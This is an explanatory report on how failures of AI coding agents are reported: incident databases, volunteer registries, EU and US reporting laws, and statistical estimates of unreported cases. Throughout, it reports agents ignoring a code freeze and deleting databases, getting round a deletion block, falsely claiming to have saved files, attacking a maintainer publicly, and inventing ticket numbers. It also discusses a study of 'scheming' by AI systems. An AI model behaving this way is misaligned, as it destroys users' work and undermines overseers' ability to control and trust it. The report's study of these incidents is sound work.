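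These changes could protect other Replit customers without those customers having to report anything. Replit also didn't need to know why the agent had ignored the freeze. The agent's own admission could not establish the reason, just as the PocketOS "confession" could not explain that agent's behaviour. A barrier between the agent and the live database helps whatever the reason, as Railway's 48-hour delay does. An investigation might also explain the behaviour, but other companies could learn from it only if Replit published the result.

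Lemkin and PocketOS's founder both had audiences that few users have, and a company that sells to software founders could hardly ignore Lemkin. A user with 40 followers could not count on the same response, though projects such as the Loss of Control Observatory search public posts for such cases.

### How the two main incident databases find their cases

If a newspaper picks up such a post, the case may enter a public database. The two best-known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

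Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database with reports, which anyone can submit through a web form. They usually send news articles, but also academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Editors decide whether each report describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and group it with other reports of the same event. Most of the contributors who described their methods come across articles in their normal reading, while some run searches or set up alerts.

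The OECD's monitor works mostly without volunteers:

1. A news intelligence platform supplies groups of articles that appear to describe the same AI-related event.
2. Language models sort each event into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
3. The system compares articles within a moving window of four days. If a newspaper returns to a story a week later, the monitor may record it as a new event.

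The monitor's larger total therefore does not mean that it covers ten times as many failures. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained. Their search covered one narrow topic, and the proportion could be quite different for coding agents.

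The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates because people review the submissions, but its coverage depends on a small group. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each. The other 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Richards and colleagues found in March 2025 that most contributors had submitted only one report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active are current or former editors of the database.

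Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, calculated that four named people had already reported about half of the 657 incidents in the database by May 2024. They also tested the process by submitting an incident to this database and to AIAAIC, a similar collection. Anyone could submit to either, but neither offered an incentive, so a victim would have to care about the public record to report.

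### Why news favours some failures over others

A database compiled from news reports contains only the incidents that journalists chose to cover. Newspaper editors want stories that readers will understand and care about, with a victim who will talk and facts that a reporter can check. The PocketOS deletion met these requirements, but the loss of a folder that one programmer rebuilds over a weekend does not, even if the same thing happens to thousands of others.

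Language adds to the effect. In the 2024 data that Agarwal and Nene examined, the most frequent sources of reports were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times, followed by five other English-language outlets. Some contributors use machine translation to find foreign cases, but they can only find those that a newspaper has covered. When an agent deletes a company's records, the incident is much harder to get into the database if the company is in Brazil or Vietnam than if it is in California.

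Small disadvantages also add up quickly over the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe. Suppose a spectacular failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter, and a dull one has a 50% chance. Then the chances of an entry are

spectacular failure: 0.9^6 = 53%

dull failure: 0.5^6 = 1.6%

The spectacular failure is about 34 times as likely to appear, even though it is less than twice as likely to pass each filter. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for agents. But they show why someone browsing the databases would get a distorted idea of which failures are common.

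News reports also tend to leave out the details developers most want, such as the model's version, its instructions and the commands it ran. Richards and colleagues cite several critics who consider this missing detail the main weakness of the AI Incident Database as a tool for preventing repeat incidents. The database's team has tried to get more information by asking companies for official responses. It also planned to have experts label incidents with likely technical causes, but no incident had such a label by March 2025.

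Richards and colleagues also describe an exception. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, a researcher was able to identify 24 separate sources of risk from the public reports because official transport investigators had published their findings. The deletion of a company's database does not normally lead to a similar official investigation.

### Small registries for coding agents

Volunteers have begun to collect agent failures that newspapers don't report. StupidLLM, a website that documents mistakes by coding agents, listed 24 incidents involving ten agents. Contributors are asked to give the agent's name, what the user wanted, what the agent did and how bad the result was. The site then assigns each case a number and a severity score from 0 to 10.

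Its entries are much closer to everyday programming than most news stories are. In one, Claude Code deleted a folder of test files after mistaking them for temporary files, which is nearly what happened to "exports". In another, the agent Devin added a pointless "Hello!" page to a website about predicting diseases. No reporter would have covered that mistake, but it may be quite typical of what agents do wrong.

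The site claims to verify every incident against source evidence but names no outside reviewer. It asks for links to posts, articles or changes on GitHub. These can confirm that someone made a complaint, and sometimes what code the agent wrote, but they can't easily establish that the agent deleted a private folder or that the user hadn't asked it to. The site has only 24 entries, so its rankings of agents depend more on who sent in reports than on which agent fails most.

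### A report from someone who wants no publicity

Suppose the programmer has spent a day rebuilding the customer's reports and would like to warn someone without the customer finding out. The public databases are little help. The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous submissions, but it works from published material, so the programmer would first have to publish the story somewhere. StupidLLM has a similar problem because it relies on links to verify reports.

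The programmer could file a report on an issue tracker under a made-up name, describing the command and the wrong assumption behind it without mentioning the customer. Other users might learn something from the report before a bot closes it. But an engineer who wanted to see the session would need the transcript, which the programmer could not post in public.

For someone using Claude Code directly, the feedback command is the best fit, provided they decline the option to open a public issue. It does not require a proof of concept or a repeat of the failure, and it gives Anthropic the evidence it would need to study the agent's decision. However, the report may include the customer's data, and no other company or user will hear about the failure unless Anthropic tells them.

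A programmer who can't share the transcript could write to Anthropic's address for safety issues and describe the folder, the command and the missing check. If the agent is OpenAI's, the safety bounty would be worth trying even if the programmer doesn't expect a reward. If the programmer's employer runs Claude Code through Amazon's cloud, the feedback command is off by default, so the report has to go to the safety address or through customer support. Whoever receives it must decide whether a deleted folder, with no attacker and no reproducible fault, deserves an engineer's time.

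## What the law requires to be reported

The programmer who lost the "exports" folder has no legal duty to tell Anthropic about it. Laws on AI put the duty to report mostly on the companies that build the systems, and cover a narrow set of failures. The EU AI Act contains two such duties. California and New York have passed laws for the developers of the most capable models, and in 2026 Illinois became the third state to do so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as using the same core template. As of May 2026, before Illinois acted, Mengesha and colleagues had found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU, California and New York.

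### Who must report, and what counts

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, which are mostly systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, or as safety components of regulated products. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable models behind coding agents. The state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

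| Duty | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority or, in some cases, the EU's AI Office | No publication required |
| EU, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No publication required |
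| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary for the legislature and governor from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar summary from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Similar summary by 2029 |

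Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the EU's definition of a serious incident. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The states set a different test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, as any of these:

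- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
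- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception of a developer is the only incident that can be reportable without any harm, which makes it a kind of near miss. An agent that deceives its user, for example by falsely reporting success, does not qualify.

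The laws also differ in what a report must contain and what must follow it. The states require little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description. Under Article 73, the provider must also investigate after reporting, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause.

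It is unclear how much of Article 73 applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* marks no change to the article, which is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, so the article may already formally apply. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as those requirements. If the postponement covers them too, a provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until they take effect.

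The reporting duty for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) expressly excludes this duty, so developers rely on a voluntary code of practice for the details. The code's third draft called for a description of the "chain of events" and an analysis of root causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* objected that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information it should use.

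### A deleted database under the AI laws

Suppose a wholesaler with 200 employees uses a coding agent that is made by one company and runs on another company's frontier model. While trying to fix a login problem, the agent finds an access key that nobody gave it and deletes the live customer database. The customers are all businesses, and the database holds orders and prices but no personal details. Nobody gets hurt. The wholesaler restores everything in two days, at a total cost of $400,000.

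Article 73 does not apply, because an ordinary coding tool is not a high-risk system. Using the tool to maintain high-risk software, such as a program that screens job applicants, would not by itself make it one. If the agent were part of a high-risk system, the system's provider would have to decide whether the loss was "serious harm to property". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying this threshold uniformly as a key problem, so one authority might consider a $400,000 loss serious while another did not.

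The model's developer faces the same question under Article 55 and would probably conclude that it owed no report, since the wholesaler recovered all its data. Even if the database belonged to a power company, the developer would not have to report the incident under the critical infrastructure category, because a disruption that ends after two days is not irreversible.

In California, New York and Illinois, the agent's behaviour could plausibly fit the definition. Using a key that nobody gave it might count as evading its user's control, and lost data could count as damage because the laws cover intangible property. But the damage would have to be more than 2,500 times as large to meet the threshold, which applies to each incident separately. If the same model caused 5,000 such losses, worth $2 billion in total, its developer would not have to report them unless the state treated the shared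 fault as a single incident.

The harness maker has no duty under the state laws unless it has also trained a frontier model, even if the deletion happened only because the harness's approval prompt failed. So on the most likely reading of all five duties, nobody has to report the deletion.

### When other laws require a report

Older laws on data protection, cybersecurity and financial markets may still require the organisation that suffered the failure to report it, whether or not AI was involved. Each row below changes one fact about the wholesaler.

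| Changed fact | Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database held personal data, and some is lost | GDPR (EU) | The firm, to a data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
| The firm is a hospital | NIS2 directive (EU) | The hospital, to a national cybersecurity body | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month for the final report |
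| The firm is a bank | Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (EU) | The bank, to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, normally within 24 hours of learning of it |
| The firm is listed on a US stock exchange | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules | The company, in a public filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |

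**Personal data.** The GDPR treats the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach, so an agent's mistake can count even if no one hacked the system. As adopted in 2016, it lets a company skip the notification if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A firm that quickly recovers every record may only need to document the breach internally. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting notifications to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Most US state breach laws concern people acquiring or viewing data without permission, so they may not cover deletions.

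**At a hospital**, NIS2 would cover the deletion if it severely disrupted services, even if it was an accident. If staff can't open patients' records and a patient is seriously harmed, the AI laws may apply too. The model's developer would have to report the incident to the AI Office under Article 55, even if the deletion harmed the patient only indirectly. In the three states, a single bodily injury could also be enough to require a report if the deletion was a "loss of control", which none of their laws defines.

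Under DORA, a bank classifies an incident by factors such as how many clients it affected, how long the disruption lasted and what data was lost. A two-day loss of its customer database would very likely count as major. American banks have a similar duty to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred.

For listed companies, the SEC has stated that an accident can be a cybersecurity incident even when nobody acted maliciously. A $400,000 loss could be material for a small company but not for a large retailer.

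Of these reports, only the listed company's filing routinely becomes public. It must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects, but the company can leave out technical details that would interfere with its response. The final reports under NIS2 and DORA must address the root cause, so they are the most likely to mention an agent, though a hospital could accurately describe the cause as a faulty automated operation without mentioning one. A bank must also indicate whether the incident originated with an outside supplier. None of the four laws specifically requires the organisation to name the model, and none requires anyone to send a copy of the report to the model's developer.

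A single deletion can therefore lead to several reports without the developer learning anything from them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* points out that reports under the AI Act and the GDPR run in parallel and neither replaces the other. The European Commission asked for comments on such overlaps when it published its draft guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Merging the forms would save companies work, but developers would benefit only if the merged form identified the model and someone forwarded it to them.

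### Where to set the threshold

Lawmakers chose high thresholds partly to keep the number of reports manageable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said SB 53's reporting system was meant to track and address severe or high-risk events promptly. An emergency office would respond less effectively to the theft of a dangerous model if that report arrived among thousands about deleted folders.

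If developers had to report every data loss caused by an AI agent, reviewing the reports could require many staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people run 10 million agent sessions a day and that one in 100,000 ends in data loss. The authorities would then receive 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. At two hours each, reviewing them would take 73,000 hours, the work of more than 40 full-time staff.

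Cost and confidentiality are also reasons not to widen reporting duties. In the findings that introduce SB 53, the California Legislature declared that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It kept reports out of public records because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A report about the wholesaler's deletion would pose less danger to the public, but it might reveal the firm's customers and the weaknesses of its systems.

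Critics say the reporting thresholds exclude most of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the EU's definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. They add that nobody has to combine or publish the reports sent to different EU authorities. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes California's threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and says it is unclear what the reports will lead to. According to CalMatters (2025), even the politicians who receive California's reports may get versions from which companies have redacted what they consider trade secrets.

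The OECD defines an AI incident much more broadly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes its definition, which includes "harm to property" without requiring the harm to be serious, so the wholesaler's deletion would qualify. The definition imposes no duty on anyone, but it shows that a government could define incidents broadly enough to include everyday losses.

The paper also argues for reporting near misses, events that nearly caused harm. It notes that formal reporting systems in aviation, health care and industry collect detailed data on near misses as well as accidents, which investigators use to review single cases and find patterns across many. For agents, the paper proposes specifying what a report should include and what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it, such as activity logs and information about the agent's tools. Under this approach, the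 wholesaler's case would be worth recording even if the cloud host had refused the deletion.

The objections about volume and cost are convincing against reporting every lost file to an emergency office within 72 hours, but much weaker against a periodic count. Large frontier developers already have to send California a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A similar summary could give the number of suspected destructive actions by model version, with details only of the worst cases, much as Microsoft counted most crashes and studied a few. New York and Illinois also charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their laws, so a shortage of public money need not stop those states from hiring more reviewers. A count also need not identify the wholesaler.

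With lower thresholds, developers might still report every suspicious deletion to avoid a penalty, including many that the user wanted. A regulator would also struggle to tell whether a high count reflected better detection or worse agents, and a developer that searched carefully could appear more dangerous than one that barely looked. Developers would therefore need to report the number of sessions and how they searched along with the counts.

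### Duties that begin with knowledge

Even with a different threshold, a developer could not report a failure it does not know about, and the deadline for reporting it would not start. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois also uses reasonable belief. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

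Suppose the wholesaler's agent had caused a reportable injury on 1 March. If the developer first read about it in a newspaper on 1 June, California's deadline would be 16 June. If the wholesaler kept quiet and the developer had no transcript, the deadline would never arrive, and the developer would have broken no reporting duty. Under the reasonable belief test, a company cannot ignore facts it already has, but it does not have to search for more.

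The reporting duty alone gives developers little reason to monitor their agents closely. A developer that does so will find more incidents it has to report, while one that keeps few records has less to disclose and is less likely to be caught withholding it. In California, a large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Many developers have other reasons to monitor their products.

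Other duties partly make up for this. Mengesha and colleagues explain that Article 72 of the AI Act and the EU's code of practice require companies to collect and analyse data about their systems after release, though neither specifies a method. The code also suggests news reports, social media and incident databases as sources for companies that sign it. In the three states, large frontier developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent auditor to check whether they comply with this and related requirements. But the frameworks that the states require concern catastrophic risks, so a company could fully follow its own framework without ever looking for failures such as a deleted customer database.

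The states also let members of the public report. California's portal is already open, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites both the public and developers to submit critical safety incidents confidentially. The wholesaler could write to the state without going through the developer, but its report would have to explain why the deletion qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the deletion does not qualify. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. SB 53 allows it to forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list the developer as a recipient.

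All three laws also require frontier developers, when they release a new model, to publish a way for people to contact them. This may be a better way for a user to reach the developer. The wholesaler could use it to describe the deletion and attach the transcript, although the laws don't require the developer to read or answer the message.

The EU comes closest to requiring users to report problems that a provider's own records might not show. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to tell its provider about serious incidents, and when they have reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Omnibus postponed this duty along with other high-risk duties, and it would not cover an ordinary coding agent even after it takes effect.

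## Estimating how many failures go unreported

A failure must pass several stages before it becomes a report that someone can use. A researcher who knew the chance of passing each stage could multiply those chances to find the reporting rate, the share of failures of a given kind that reach a given recipient. The following example uses invented chances and starts with 1,000 cases in which an agent deletes a folder that its user wanted to keep.

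| Stage | Chance of getting through | Cases left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices the loss | 0.5 | 500 |
| The user traces it to the agent | 0.7 | 350 |
| The evidence survives | 0.8 | 280 |
| The user reports it | 0.05 | 14 |
| A team that can fix the cause receives and understands the report | 0.5 | 7 |

reporting rate = 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.007, or 0.7%

The team gets one usable report for about every 143 deletions (1 / 0.007). Each probability applies only to the cases that remain after the earlier steps. For instance, the 5% is the share of users who report the loss, out of those who noticed it, blamed the agent and kept the evidence. A survey of all users would give a lower figure, and using it here would double-count the cases lost at earlier steps.

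Because the chances multiply, improving the weakest stage helps most. If every user kept the transcript, the rate of usable reports would rise only from 0.7% to about 0.9%. If a quarter of the remaining users reported the deletion instead of a twentieth, it would rise to 3.5%. Errors in the guesses also multiply, so if all five were twice the true value, the real rate would be 32 times lower, or one usable report for about every 4,600 deletions.

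The vendor's own monitoring may catch some of the 99.3% of deletions that produce no usable report. If it independently caught 2% of all the deletions, the vendor would learn of about 2.7% from monitoring and reports combined.

### How long the first report takes

Suppose people run a million agent sessions a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions happens 100 times a day. At a reporting rate of 0.7%, the first usable report arrives after about a day and a half on average. A failure that occurs once in ten million sessions happens only every ten days, so the average wait for a usable report is almost four years.

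These are averages, and some waits are much longer. For the rare failure, the chance that no usable report has arrived is 37% after four years and 5% after almost twelve. If the team needs ten reports to recognise a pattern, it will wait about two weeks for the common failure and 39 years for the rare one. Developers replace their models many times in such a period, and a rare fault could carry over from one model to the next unreported.

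The wait for a first usable report is much shorter if people are more likely to report severe failures. Suppose an agent destroys a company's live database. The company has a 95% chance of noticing, a 90% chance of tracing the damage to the agent and a 90% chance of keeping the evidence. If it does all three, there is a 50% chance that it reports the failure, and the vendor has an 80% chance of understanding the report. About 31% of these failures then produce a usable report. Even if such a failure happens only once in ten million sessions, the first usable report arrives after about a month, by which time roughly three companies have lost a database.

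The higher reporting rate for severe failures also makes them overrepresented in the vendor's reports. If 1,000 of 100,000 failures are severe, the vendor receives about 308 reports of severe failures and 693 of minor ones. Severe failures make up 1% of all failures but 31% of the reports. An analyst who multiplied all report counts by 143 would estimate 44,000 severe failures instead of 1,000.

Severity makes a failure more likely to be reported only if someone notices the damage. If an agent exposes a customer list, the company has a 5% chance of finding out, and the other probabilities are the same as in the database example, the reporting rate falls to 1.6% and the average wait rises to about 20 months.

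### The Loss of Control Observatory's count

A researcher would need a count of real failures to replace these invented numbers. The Loss of Control Observatory is one attempt to collect such failures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The prototype study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), searched for posts on X in which people shared evidence of an AI system misbehaving.

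The study looks for "scheming", which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. It also counts related behaviour that has only one of these two features, such as an agent that openly ignores an instruction. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four steps:

1. The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
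2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep anything doubtful, and 183,420 posts passed.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming or related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
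4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, partly by comparing their wording, and checked 14 widely shared cases by hand. This left 698 incidents.

The abstract describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but they had passed only a loose filter, and about one in 200 had strong enough evidence to count. The final count of 698 incidents also depends heavily on the scoring threshold. 516 of them scored exactly 5, the minimum, so requiring a 6 would have left 182.

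To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts that the researchers had selected. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is good evidence that Claude can apply the scale about as well as a person. The test doesn't show how many genuine cases the cheaper model threw out.

Some of the incidents closely resemble the failures that users of coding agents complain about. Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files to disk, and repeated the claim twice when asked. It had kept them only in the text of the session, and they disappeared when the software condensed that text to save space. Another agent, which was blocked from deleting files, found a different way to delete them. In the one incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer who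 had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library.

The 698 incidents are still not a count of agent failures in general. The scoring model was instructed to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, so the mistaken deletion of the "exports" folder would probably not have qualified. The study also includes chatbots that took no action on anyone's computer, such as Grok, which told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

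The boundary is also hard to apply. Among their examples of real harm, Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent in Google's Antigravity coding tool that was supposed to clear a cache but erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. They accept that the most serious cases may result from misunderstood instructions rather than scheming.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. A general increase in talk about misbehaving AI therefore doesn't fully explain the rise. The researchers think scheming may have become more common, but they say wider use of agents and changes in what people report could also be causes.

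The researchers also caution that X has many users who work in technology, that employees often can't publish transcripts from work, that less technical users may not recognise a failure when they see one, and that some screenshots may be fake. They think the true number of cases is almost certainly higher, but say nobody can tell how much higher without seeing the developers' own monitoring data.

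### The count later in 2026

The Observatory kept counting incidents after the study. Its report of 28 August recorded 158 for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*, which relies on the Guardian's coverage, gives 338 for 9 July to 7 August and adds that most caused no significant harm.

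| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The daily rate in July was about the same as in February and March. News reports emphasised that the number had almost doubled in a month, but if the Observatory used the same method throughout, June was unusually quiet and the count returned to its earlier level in July. The series is much stronger evidence of a large increase during the winter than of a steady rise since then.

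According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), software developers posted most of the year's cases, and the Observatory still thinks its figures are probably too low.

Even so, the Observatory finds far more cases of this type than databases built mainly from news. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July, while the Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents in their study.

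### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of public reports depends on how much people use agents, how often the agents fail and how often someone posts about it:

reports = sessions × failures per session × share of failures that someone posts

Very different developments can therefore produce the same 4.9-fold increase. The figures in this table are invented:

| Scenario | Sessions | Failures per session | Share posted | Reports |
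|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents become less reliable | × 1 | × 4.9 | × 1 | × 4.9 |
| Use grows quickly while agents improve | × 7 | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 4.9 |
| All three increase | × 2.5 | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 |

A regulator might want to restrict agents in the case shown in the top row, but in the middle row each session has become safer, even though more people are harmed.

The Observatory's comparison with general discussion accounts only for changes in the share of incidents that people post about. If people became 1.7 times as likely to post about an incident, as they did about misbehaving AI in general, the remaining increase would be about 2.9-fold. Some of that would still come from wider use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, more than quadrupling. At that pace, spending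 would have grown about 1.6-fold in the roughly four months between the midpoints of the first and last months of the Observatory's study.

Spending is a poor substitute for a count of sessions, however. Prices change, and the use of agents may have grown much faster than AI spending as a whole, because the agent software OpenClaw and several models suited to agents appeared during those months. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 and then by 1.6 leaves about a 1.8-fold increase, but this is not a reliable estimate of the change in the failure rate. General discussion may have grown because more people were using AI, in which case the calculation removes the same growth twice.

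Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and exposure separately. The analyst starts with a precise question, such as "Each month, in how many of the coding sessions where an agent can run commands does it delete something the user wanted to keep?" The analyst then estimates and compares the trends in deletions and sessions. If sessions are increasing but deletions per session are falling, the framework classifies the problem as "mitigating". If both are increasing, the problem is "escalating".

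This method can work even when most failures go unreported, as long as the reporting rate stays the same. Suppose reports of deleted folders rise from 40 a month to 100 while the number of sessions triples. Reports per session have fallen by 17%, and if the reporting rate is constant, the failure rate has fallen by 17% too. But if users have become 20% less likely to report a failure, the failure rate has risen by about 4%. A moderate trend in reports is therefore weak evidence of a change in the failure rate, unless other evidence shows that the reporting rate was stable.

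Entries in a database may also differ greatly in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm by people in the United States, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each describing one person, and twelve for 2025. Those twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few of them summarised whole groups of cases. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the number of recorded conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, and most of that larger increase came from how editors wrote a few entries.

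### Cyera's list of damage at companies

Cyera, which sells data security software, compiled a list of cases closer to ordinary accidents with agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to help clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results. They kept 344 cases relevant to companies, of which 188 involved no attacker.

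The largest group in Halamish and Tokarev's list is the 65 cases in which an agent deleted files, databases or code. They also count 30 cases in which an agent disrupted a service or a physical system, and 19 in which it lost or wasted money. They found only 23 "silent" failures, such as invented records or faked test results. That count is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because a case could enter the list only after someone had discovered it and described it in public.

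There are several reasons to treat the study's totals with caution. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, or 30 more than the study's total of 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but the study doesn't explain the difference. It also lists three separate incidents that each led to a bill of exactly $47,000, which could be a coincidence or one incident counted three times. It says that some data was permanently lost in the PocketOS deletion, although PocketOS's founder and Railway both said that Railway had recovered the data. A "verified" case may therefore contain details that the people involved have corrected.

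The list also shows a sharp rise. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a jump in December. They attribute the jump to companies adopting coding agents, which increased exposure, so it doesn't imply that each session became more dangerous.

Cyera also believes it sees only a fraction of the problem, particularly for data loss and excessive permissions. Its evidence is what customers have told it in private. It is reasonable to expect companies to tell a security supplier about failures they would never publish, but Cyera profits when companies worry about their agents, and it doesn't say how many of these private cases there are.

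### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many failures are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the larger the estimated population.

Suppose that one list contains 200 agent failures and another contains 150, and that ten failures appear on both. The first list has captured ten of the 150 failures on the second, or one in 15. If it has captured the same share of all failures, its 200 entries are one fifteenth of the total:

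estimated total = 200 × 150 / 10 = 3,000

The two lists contain 340 different failures (200 + 150 − 10), so about 2,660 would be missing from both. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 5 shared failures instead of 10, the estimated total would be 6,000, and with 15 it would be 2,000.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure any more likely to be on the other. That is rarely true of public incidents, since dramatic cases are more likely than ordinary ones to enter both lists. The following invented numbers would produce exactly the same two lists:

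| Kind of failure | True number | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 36 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Ordinary | 24,000 | 182 | 132 | 1 |
| All | 24,036 | 200 | 150 | 10 |

The true total is now about eight times the estimate. Nine of the ten shared failures come from the small dramatic group, which makes the lists seem much more complete than they are. An analyst who estimated the two groups separately would get 36 dramatic failures (18 × 18 / 9) and 24,024 ordinary ones (182 × 132 / 1). Both results are close to the truth, but the estimate for ordinary failures depends on a single shared case and would have halved if the analyst had found two.

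Lists can also overlap because one copies from the other. Cyera drew on the AI Incident Database, so any case on both lists may be there only because Cyera's researchers found it in the database. Such copying would make the estimate too low as well.

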